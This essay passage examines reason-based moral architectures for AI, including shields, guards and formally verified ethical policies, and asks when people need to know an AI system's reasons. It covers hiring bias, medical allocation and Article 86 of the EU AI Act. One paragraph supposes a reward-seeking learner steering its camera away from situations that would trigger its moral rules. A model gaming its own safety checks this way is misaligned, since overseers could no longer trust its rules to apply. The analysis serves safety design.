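The 2024 paper contains no experiments, but *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a first working version in a simulated bridge world. Dargasz separates moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, from moral goals, such as rescuing someone. Under a constraint, the robot can continue its delivery as long as it avoids the forbidden actions. When it has a moral goal, a separate neural network trained to achieve that goal takes over.

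In her initial tests, the robot learned reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations that followed from them. But the feedback came from a program with prewritten rules, and human judges may contradict one another. If one ranked rescue above waiting and another did the reverse, their corrections would not form a consistent ranking. Baum and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to AI agents of almost any kind, including language models. A *moral module* applies the written reasons and lists the permissible types of action. A *decision-making module*, which contains the original agent, proposes a particular action. A *guard* checks the proposal and can block it. For example, if the agent proposes to report an emergency by phone, the guard may block the call because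 the number is not an emergency number.

Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but give no measurements. They plan to test how much the constraints reduce the agent's performance, how reliably it follows them, and how well it can learn from human advisers. Until then, the main experimental support for the approach comes from a simple simulated world.

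### Proving what an agent will do

Written reasons also make it possible to prove things about a system rather than test it case by case. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied agents whose beliefs, goals and plans are separate items in a program. They gave the agents an ethical policy that ranks principles by importance. If every available plan violates some principle, the agent should pick the plan with the least serious violations. A pilotless aircraft, for example, might have to choose between landing on a road with people on it and damaging itself in a field.

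To check that the agent does so, they used a *model checker*, a program that explores every way another program could run, given the beliefs it might receive. They could prove that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available, to the best of its beliefs. Unlike a behavioural test, a model checker can cover every case, provided the program is small enough and the possible beliefs form a fixed list. The proof also establishes the grounds for the agent's choice, since the program uses the beliefs and the ranking to select a plan.

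However, the proof covers only what the agent does with its beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes a field is empty may land on a group of hikers, and the proof would still hold. The proof also applies only to the policy the researchers checked. Baum and colleagues' robot changes its rules whenever a judge corrects it, so someone would have to repeat the proof after each correction.

### What the assessor no longer has to infer

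Suppose the hospital uses two written rules to decide who gets its last intensive-care bed. One patient's greater need is a reason to give that patient the bed, and a signed refusal of intensive care is a reason not to. The refusal takes priority over need. An assessor could then learn much by reading the rules that she would otherwise have to infer.

The program's record lists the facts it used and the rules they triggered. The ranking shows which reason wins when reasons conflict, though it doesn't give numerical weights. The record also shows opposing considerations, so if the needier patient has signed a refusal, the assessor can see that his need counted in his favour and that the refusal overrode it. Even if none of the 2,000 patients signed a refusal, she can see from the rules that the program would respect one.

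She can also tell how far the pattern extends, because the program derives the same obligations whenever it has the same facts, unless it has to break a tie at random. Dargasz calls this *moral robustness*, meaning that morally insignificant changes in a situation should not lead to morally significant changes in behaviour.

The rules also limit which aims the system could be acting on. No rule refers to audits, so the rules can't produce the behaviour of System C, which helps the needier patient only when it expects an audit. But the assessor can't learn from the rules whether a feature makes an action right. If a rule gave priority to ambulance patients, she could find it immediately, but she would still need a moral view to recognise it as a mistake.

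Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, argues for combining such designs with research on explanations. Researchers in machine ethics look for moral constraints that engineers can program into a system. Explanations can help engineers find defects in those constraints and determine who is responsible for a bad outcome. The constraints can in turn provide the explanations. If the hospital's program tells a family that it withheld the bed because of a signed refusal, the explanation is faithful as long as the program takes it from the rule it used.

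Speith also considers the worry that explicit moral rules make a machine easier to corrupt. Someone who broke into the hospital's computer could reverse the priority of refusal over need by changing one line. He answers that explanations also help to find the source of such corruption. He thinks all of this is worthwhile even if machines aren't moral agents, as long as it makes their behaviour a little more morally desirable.

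### Reasons in the filter, rewards in the learner

Suppose Kant's shopkeeper installs a till that can't charge more than the marked price. Its rule is easy to read and protects every child from being overcharged, but the shopkeeper still cares only about profit. One might say the same of the robot. When it waits, the shield has removed the action "down", and the learner picks whichever remaining action best serves the delivery. Even the network that carries out rescues has learned to do so for reward.

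The reply is that we should judge the robot as a whole, because the shield and the learner are parts of one system, whereas the shopkeeper is an agent separate from his till. That system stays off the bridge because someone is standing there, and it would cross if the bridge were clear. This is enough to identify the basis of the decision to wait, though it may not be enough for moral worth, and the designers don't claim that it is. Dargasz accepts that artificial agents lack genuine motives in the human sense, and Jahn and colleagues take no position on whether their agents are moral agents.

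The reply works best when the rules leave only one option, as they do when one patient needs the bed more and neither has refused it. When they leave several, we know why the system avoided the forbidden actions but not why it chose one of the others. Jahn and colleagues' own example of a hypothetical AI therapist shows how much the rules can leave unexplained. The therapist starts with rules to protect private information and to follow a patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. His location is private, so the therapist does nothing. An adviser objects, and the therapist gains a rule to report foreseeable harm, which takes priority over privacy.

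In another message, the patient says the same but asks the therapist not to intervene. Neither the rule about harm nor the rule about wishes takes priority, so the moral module permits both reporting the danger and respecting his request. The language model then chooses between them, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is or how its choice would affect the therapy. The written reasons explain why both actions were permitted, but not why the model chose one over the other. To find that out, an assessor would have to examine the model by the same imperfect methods as before.

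A learner might also find ways to keep the rules from applying. A delivery robot earns its reward sooner if it doesn't have to stop for rescues. If it chooses where to point its camera, training could favour routes on which it rarely sees the river. The shield would then work perfectly on the facts it received, but the learner's pursuit of reward would determine which facts those were. This can't happen in the bridge world that Baum and colleagues describe, because the environment supplies all the morally relevant facts. Elsewhere, engineers could reduce the risk by giving the shield a camera that the learner doesn't control.

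### Where the facts come from

That camera would still need a trained model to recognise a drowning person. If the model learned from photographs in which most people in the water wore orange life jackets, it might report D whenever there is orange in the river, and miss a swimmer in a dark coat. The record would read "someone was drowning, so the robot attempted a rescue", although the robot had responded to a life jacket. The hospital's rules would have the same problem if an opaque model estimated need from the means of arrival, because System B's proxy would then be in the description of the facts instead of the decision.

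Defenders can reply that the remaining problem is smaller. An assessor no longer has to test the whole system's moral behaviour, only whether it recognises a drowning person. She can test this with pictures on which everyone agrees about the answer. If the robot ignores someone in the water, she can check whether the model failed to recognise the drowning person or the rules failed to require a rescue, and so learn which part to repair.

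This is a good reply for facts such as whether someone is in the water, but it is weaker for the facts the therapist needs. To apply its rules, the therapist must judge whether harm is foreseeable and whether information is sensitive. People disagree about both partly because they disagree about what matters morally. A model that makes these judgments therefore makes part of the moral decision before the rules apply.

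The same difficulty arises when the system turns its obligations into actions. Baum and colleagues assume that the program can already identify, in every situation, which first steps would fulfil each obligation. That is reasonable on a small grid, but a guard that checks whether a chatbot's next sentence respects a patient's privacy may need another trained model, and Jahn and colleagues accept that such checks may be "probabilistic at best".

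### Can the list be complete?

If McDowell is right that nobody can write moral judgment down as a set of rules, no such list will ever be complete. Jahn and colleagues agree that nobody could write every rule for a therapist in advance. They propose extending the list through feedback on particular cases, as happened after the therapist failed to report the danger. Default rules suit this because a new exception can override an old rule without replacing it.

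But the feedback comes after the mistake, which may be too late for the patient in the park. The reason a judge gives must also, in Baum and colleagues' definition, be one of the facts the system can already label. If the person on the bridge is a small child and the system has a label only for "person", feedback can't teach it to take more care with children until someone adds a new label and a way of recognising when it applies.

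Ranking reasons is also a crude way to compare them. The robot that has learned to put rescue first will push someone off the bridge even if the rescue has a 1 per cent chance of success. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about the dilemma depend on the chance of success and on how severe the harm would be. She suggests that future versions could use expected outcomes to set priorities. In the simple version of the logic, two lesser reasons also can't combine to outweigh a greater one. Graff's *Decision-makers without Reasons* develops a numerical version that allows reasons to add up.

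A deeper disagreement is about whether reasons stay the same from case to case. Jahn and colleagues think that they typically do. On their view, harm counts against an action in both therapy and transport, and a new setting only adds considerations that may override it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), argues that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason at all in another. A patient's wish is normally a reason to follow it. But if a violent partner is dictating the patient's messages, the stated wish gives no reason to follow it, not even a weak one that something else outweighs. Engineers could add a rule that cancels the old one in such cases, but if Dancy is right, they can't expect to list every case.

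An incomplete list of rules is still more useful to an assessor than an unknown one. She can see that the therapist has no rule about coercion before anyone comes to harm, but might need thousands of conversations to find the same gap in a language model. This advantage shrinks as the list grows. Ten rules make 45 pairs that might conflict, and 1,000 rules make 499,500. A reader could inspect any line of such a long list and still be unable to foresee what the whole list would imply. Written reasons are therefore most useful for narrow tasks, which is also where Graff thinks systems that function morally may be feasible. Allocating a hospital bed may be narrow enough, but a therapist has to respond to whatever its patients bring up.

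## Is it necessary to know the reasons if the conduct is reliably good?

Suppose one of the hospital's systems had run for ten years and given the last bed to the right patient every time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would still object if it had no reasons, but most patients' families would probably be content. Investigating a system's reasons takes time and often fails, so anyone who demands an investigation should be able to say what it is for.

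### Trusting what works

Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use this example to show that people can sensibly trust what they don't understand. Patients rely on clinical trials and on the agencies that check them. Understanding a system better can also make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues give the example of a simple, transparent program for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but also marks down anyone who drives a red sports car.

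Requiring an explanation can also lead to deaths. If an opaque program misses 2 in every 100 cancers and an explainable one misses 5, a hospital that sees 1,000 cancers a year will miss 30 more by choosing the explainable one. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first for this reason. It is less clear how often hospitals face such a choice. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

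Buijsman compares the case for accuracy to John Rawls's account of criminal trials. A trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, even though it sometimes gets a case wrong. On this view, a patient who loses out through a rare mistake by a very accurate system has had bad luck, but nobody has treated her unjustly.

Some defenders of opaque systems want experts to confirm that a system's outputs are a sound guide to the decision, in addition to a good test score. A program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces might do well on a test, but it would not get this confirmation, because experts don't accept the shape of a face as a sign of criminality. The requirement is sensible, but to meet it, somebody has to know at least what kind of information the system uses.

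### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

We let judges pass sentence without knowing how their brains produce their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We usually explain what people do by their beliefs and aims, as when we say a doctor ordered a scan because she suspected a stroke. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of a machine's decisions should be similar and need not describe its inner workings.

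Explaining a system's conduct by its beliefs can miss a technical fault. If a sensor reports oxygen levels in the wrong units, we might say that the system rejected a patient because it "believed" she was well. That may be true, but the engineer repairing the system needs to know that the units were wrong.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this makes them transparent enough. However mysterious people's minds are, nobody would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, whereas some researchers fear that an AI system might do so as a strange way of carrying out its instructions. Machines may also discriminate in ways that are new and harder to detect, while human racism is at least familiar. According to Hill, what matters is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden processes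 are. Human minds evolved slowly and are much alike, but developers change AI systems quickly and train them on different data for different goals.

This answers the charge of a double standard well, because it applies the same test to people and AI systems. Hill would not entrust important decisions to people either if they were as varied and changeable as AI systems. But by the same test, a program that has done one narrow task for twenty years, without anyone altering it or its surroundings, may need less inspection than a newly appointed judge.

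### A justification instead of an explanation

Babic and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on comparing human and machine minds. They think decision-makers owe people a justification, which gives the normative reasons for a decision, rather than an explanation, which gives the motivating ones.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that the usual methods can explain complex models. LIME, a popular method, builds a simple model that gives the same answer as the original for one applicant and for others very like him, then presents the simple model's weights as the explanation. The weights may be quite different for another applicant. Babic and colleagues consider this a rationalisation of the decision, and would rather promise only a justification, which people can provide.

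In their main example, a program has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. The people in charge could justify this by comparing his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years of life he would gain with those of other patients. They could do this without knowing how the program works internally. Tom can dispute the comparison, and having to produce it gives the people in charge an occasion to reconsider their policy.

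But Babic and colleagues also allow that a justification may include a rule that Tom's race must never enter into the decision. If the program used his race, it broke the rule, even if it gave him the place in the queue that his medical condition justified. So nobody can offer Tom this justification without knowing something about the basis of the program's decision.

They compare their view to the work of an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't speculate about her motives. In a footnote, they make an exception for evidence that she took a bribe. A bribe doesn't make the arguments in her ruling any worse, but it may matter because she will probably rule for the highest bidder next time, or because she never really considered the other side's case, and both concerns can also arise about an AI system.

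### Reliable so far

If a system makes no mistakes in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for cases of the kind we sampled. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. No amount of daylight testing would have revealed this problem. A system that relies on a proxy can have an excellent record until it meets a case where the proxy no longer matches what matters. This is why Haas and colleagues value evidence of moral competence as well as good performance.

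We usually have only a record of a system's past conduct, and its reasons are part of the evidence about whether that conduct will stay good. If we knew that it would stay good in all future cases, this argument for knowing the reasons would no longer apply.

Even a reliable system may not lead to reliable decisions, because a person often has the final say. In one study that Buijsman describes, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with advice from a program that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the program, they usually kept their own answer. In another study, 181 professional recruiters did worse with a program that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort when using the more accurate one.

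The evidence that the recruiters needed explanations is mixed. Common kinds of explanation, such as scores for the importance of each input, have made little or no difference to people's performance. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the program's answers easier to check reduced overreliance. There is therefore stronger evidence that accuracy isn't enough than that explanations are the solution.

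### Correcting a decision and being heard

People sometimes accept the facts behind a decision but reject the reasoning. Suppose the charity's model turns a family down because it counts a one-off insurance payment as regular income. The family agrees they received the payment but thinks it shouldn't count. If the refusal letter cites their savings instead, they may spend weeks proving they have none, and the model will turn them down again. Buijsman argues that people need to know what led to a decision to make a good case against it. The charity needs to know too, or it will repeat the mistake with other families.

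Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, propose a different kind of transparency, in which people are told what goals a system serves and how far it achieves them. The family could then object to the goals, or point out that the model often fails to achieve them. But Buijsman notes that this kind of information helps people challenge a system as a whole much more than the reasoning in one decision.

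Some philosophers add that decision-makers owe people *due consideration* of their claims. Suppose a charity's caseworker throws away a family's letter unread and refuses them a grant, and they happen not to be entitled to one. The refusal was correct and the charity can justify it, but the family can still complain that nobody considered their letter. To find out whether they would have the same complaint about a model's refusal, an assessor must know whether anything in the letter could have changed the output. She can test this by changing the letter, without a full account of how the model works.

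The charity might reply that its staff considered claims like the family's when they designed the model. That reply is fair if the family's claim is a common one, such as low income, but much weaker if it is an unusual one that nobody on the staff thought of.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) assumes that only humans can be responsible for what an AI system does, and argues that those responsible owe reasons to the people it affects. They don't always need the system's own reasons to do this. The charity's director could truthfully tell the family that she uses the model because it makes fewer mistakes than her staff did. Her answer explains why she relied on the model but not why it turned them down, so the family may reasonably want to know more.

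### Herbert, April and the hiring program

A person who makes decisions with a machine's help may also need to know the machine's reasons. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that somebody should be responsible when a serious decision wrongs someone, which often means a person must make the final decision. But people are directly responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. For example, if someone turns on a light and, through a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour, she isn't directly responsible for the harm.

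Herbert is hiring a manager, and a program recommends three finalists. April, a Black woman, isn't one of them, though she is in the program's top ten and Herbert had independently put her in his top three. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good reasons to keep considering her, but they aren't conclusive, and an organisation Herbert trusts has certified that the program is reliable.

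The program may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected a pattern that Herbert missed, for example that people with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He will discriminate against April if he follows the program and it is biased, but he may harm the company if he overrules it and the pattern is real. Since he can't tell which is true, his choice will be arbitrary. If he rejects her and the program was biased, he isn't directly responsible for discriminating against her, because he had no way of knowing.

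The program can improve Herbert's decisions only when it disagrees with him, so it matters that he can respond sensibly to these disagreements, even if they are rare.

Herbert could also rely on past results. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes helps. If the program had been right in 70 of their last 100 disagreements, he would have a good reason to follow it. In hiring, though, it is hard to know who was right, because the company never sees how rejected applicants would have done. Even with a reliable record of 70 out of 100, Herbert wouldn't know whether the program was wrong about April, or whether he was discriminating against her.

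A justification wouldn't help Herbert either. Whether or not the program was biased, there might be good grounds for rejecting April, such as another applicant's longer experience. Herbert needs to know why the program actually rejected her. If its grounds include her postcode and hobbies, he has reason to suspect discrimination, even though her race isn't among them. He can then check how the program rates applicants who are otherwise similar.

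The program's reasons would also show Herbert whether his disagreement with it is about the facts or about how much they should matter. If the program recorded two years of experience and Herbert counted five, one of those figures is wrong, and he can check April's application again.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a bribe that April's mother paid to get her into Yale. The hiring program no longer counts the degree in April's favour and treats the bribe as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, whom they describe as a man of low moral character, also disregards the degree but thinks an employee from a rich, well-connected family would be an asset. If he learns only that the program would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he can't tell whether the bribe counted against her or merely cancelled the value of her degree. He agrees with the program about the degree but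 not about the bribe, so he needs to know how it counted each one.

This argument requires the explanation to be faithful. If Herbert reads that the program rejected April for lack of experience, when it actually rejected her because of her postcode, he will settle the disagreement confidently and wrongly. Baum and colleagues suggest obtaining reasons from a simpler system that imitates the original in similar cases, much as LIME does, but Babic and colleagues reject this kind of method. The case of Herbert and April shows why somebody may need a system's reasons, but not that such a method can find them.

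Buijsman suggests avoiding the problem by giving the program a different job. For example, a program can suggest which tests a patient with possible sepsis should have, and leave the doctor to make the diagnosis from the results. An insurer can let a program approve straightforward claims and pass the others to employees, who decide without its advice. Any customer whose claim is rejected can then ask a person for the reasons.

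This is a practical solution for many decisions, but the program's reasons may still matter. If it sent nearly all claims from one district to the employees, honest customers there would wait longer for their money. An employee could explain why she approved or rejected a claim, but not why the program had sent it to her.

### How much is enough?

Some of these arguments require knowledge of the actual decision basis, while for other purposes a sound justification is enough.

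| Purpose | Is a sound justification enough? | What else must someone know? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a patient that the outcome was acceptable | Usually | How the system decided, if the justification makes a claim about that |
| Predicting decisions in new kinds of cases | No | Which features the system relies on and what aim it serves |
| Correcting a repeated mistake | No | What caused it |
| Checking that someone's claim received consideration | No | Whether the claim could have changed the decision |
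| Settling a disagreement with the system | No | Its reasons and what each counted for |

How hard people should try to learn a system's reasons depends partly on the stakes. Baum and colleagues don't think somebody needs to answer for every film a streaming service recommends. They also accept that a self-driving car may have no time to explain an emergency to its driver, and that it might be right to let the car act alone if it is clearly safer. Babic and colleagues see no point in justifying each trade a high-speed program makes, but think patients competing for scarce treatment may have a right to a justification.

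The answer also depends on how much future cases will differ from past ones. Suppose an opaque program makes mistakes in 2 per cent of familiar cases and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while a program with a known and sound decision basis makes mistakes in 4 per cent of both. If *q* is the proportion of unfamiliar cases, the opaque program's error rate is 2 + 48*q* per cent, so it is the better choice only if fewer than one case in 24 is unfamiliar. In practice, nobody will know these numbers exactly, and the error rate in cases that nobody has seen is especially hard to estimate.

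To blame a person for a system's decision, we need to know both what the system relied on and what that person knew or should have known. If the hiring program discriminated against April, its developers may deserve blame if they ignored warnings, but perhaps not if they took every reasonable precaution.

Redress doesn't always require knowing the reasons for a decision. If the job is still open, a competent person can reassess April's application from scratch without knowing why the program rejected her. If the job has been filled and April wants compensation for discrimination, she needs evidence that her race or sex affected the decision. The company can't answer that claim just by showing that the person it appointed was also well qualified.

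### What Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives some people a right to an explanation. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. It does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

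She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision, and of "the main elements of the decision taken". April could use this right if Herbert's company were in the EU. A family that the charity turned down probably could not, because the entry on welfare benefits covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is safer to assume that people can rely on it from December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III. The right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. One could still argue that people already have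 the right, because Article 86 is in a different chapter, in a section on remedies.

It is unclear whether the right covers the system's reasons. The company might describe the program's role by telling April that the program ranked the applicants and Herbert chose from the top three. The "main elements" are those of the company's decision. Herbert could give his own reasons if he weighed the applications himself. But if he simply adopted the ranking, April could argue that the main elements must include whatever lowered her rank, since nothing else decided her case.

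Article 86 also doesn't include a test for whether an explanation is faithful. A 2022 Canadian bill, which Babic and colleagues quote, would have more explicitly required the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", which clearly means the basis for the system's decision. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone could provide such reasons or factors for a large language model.
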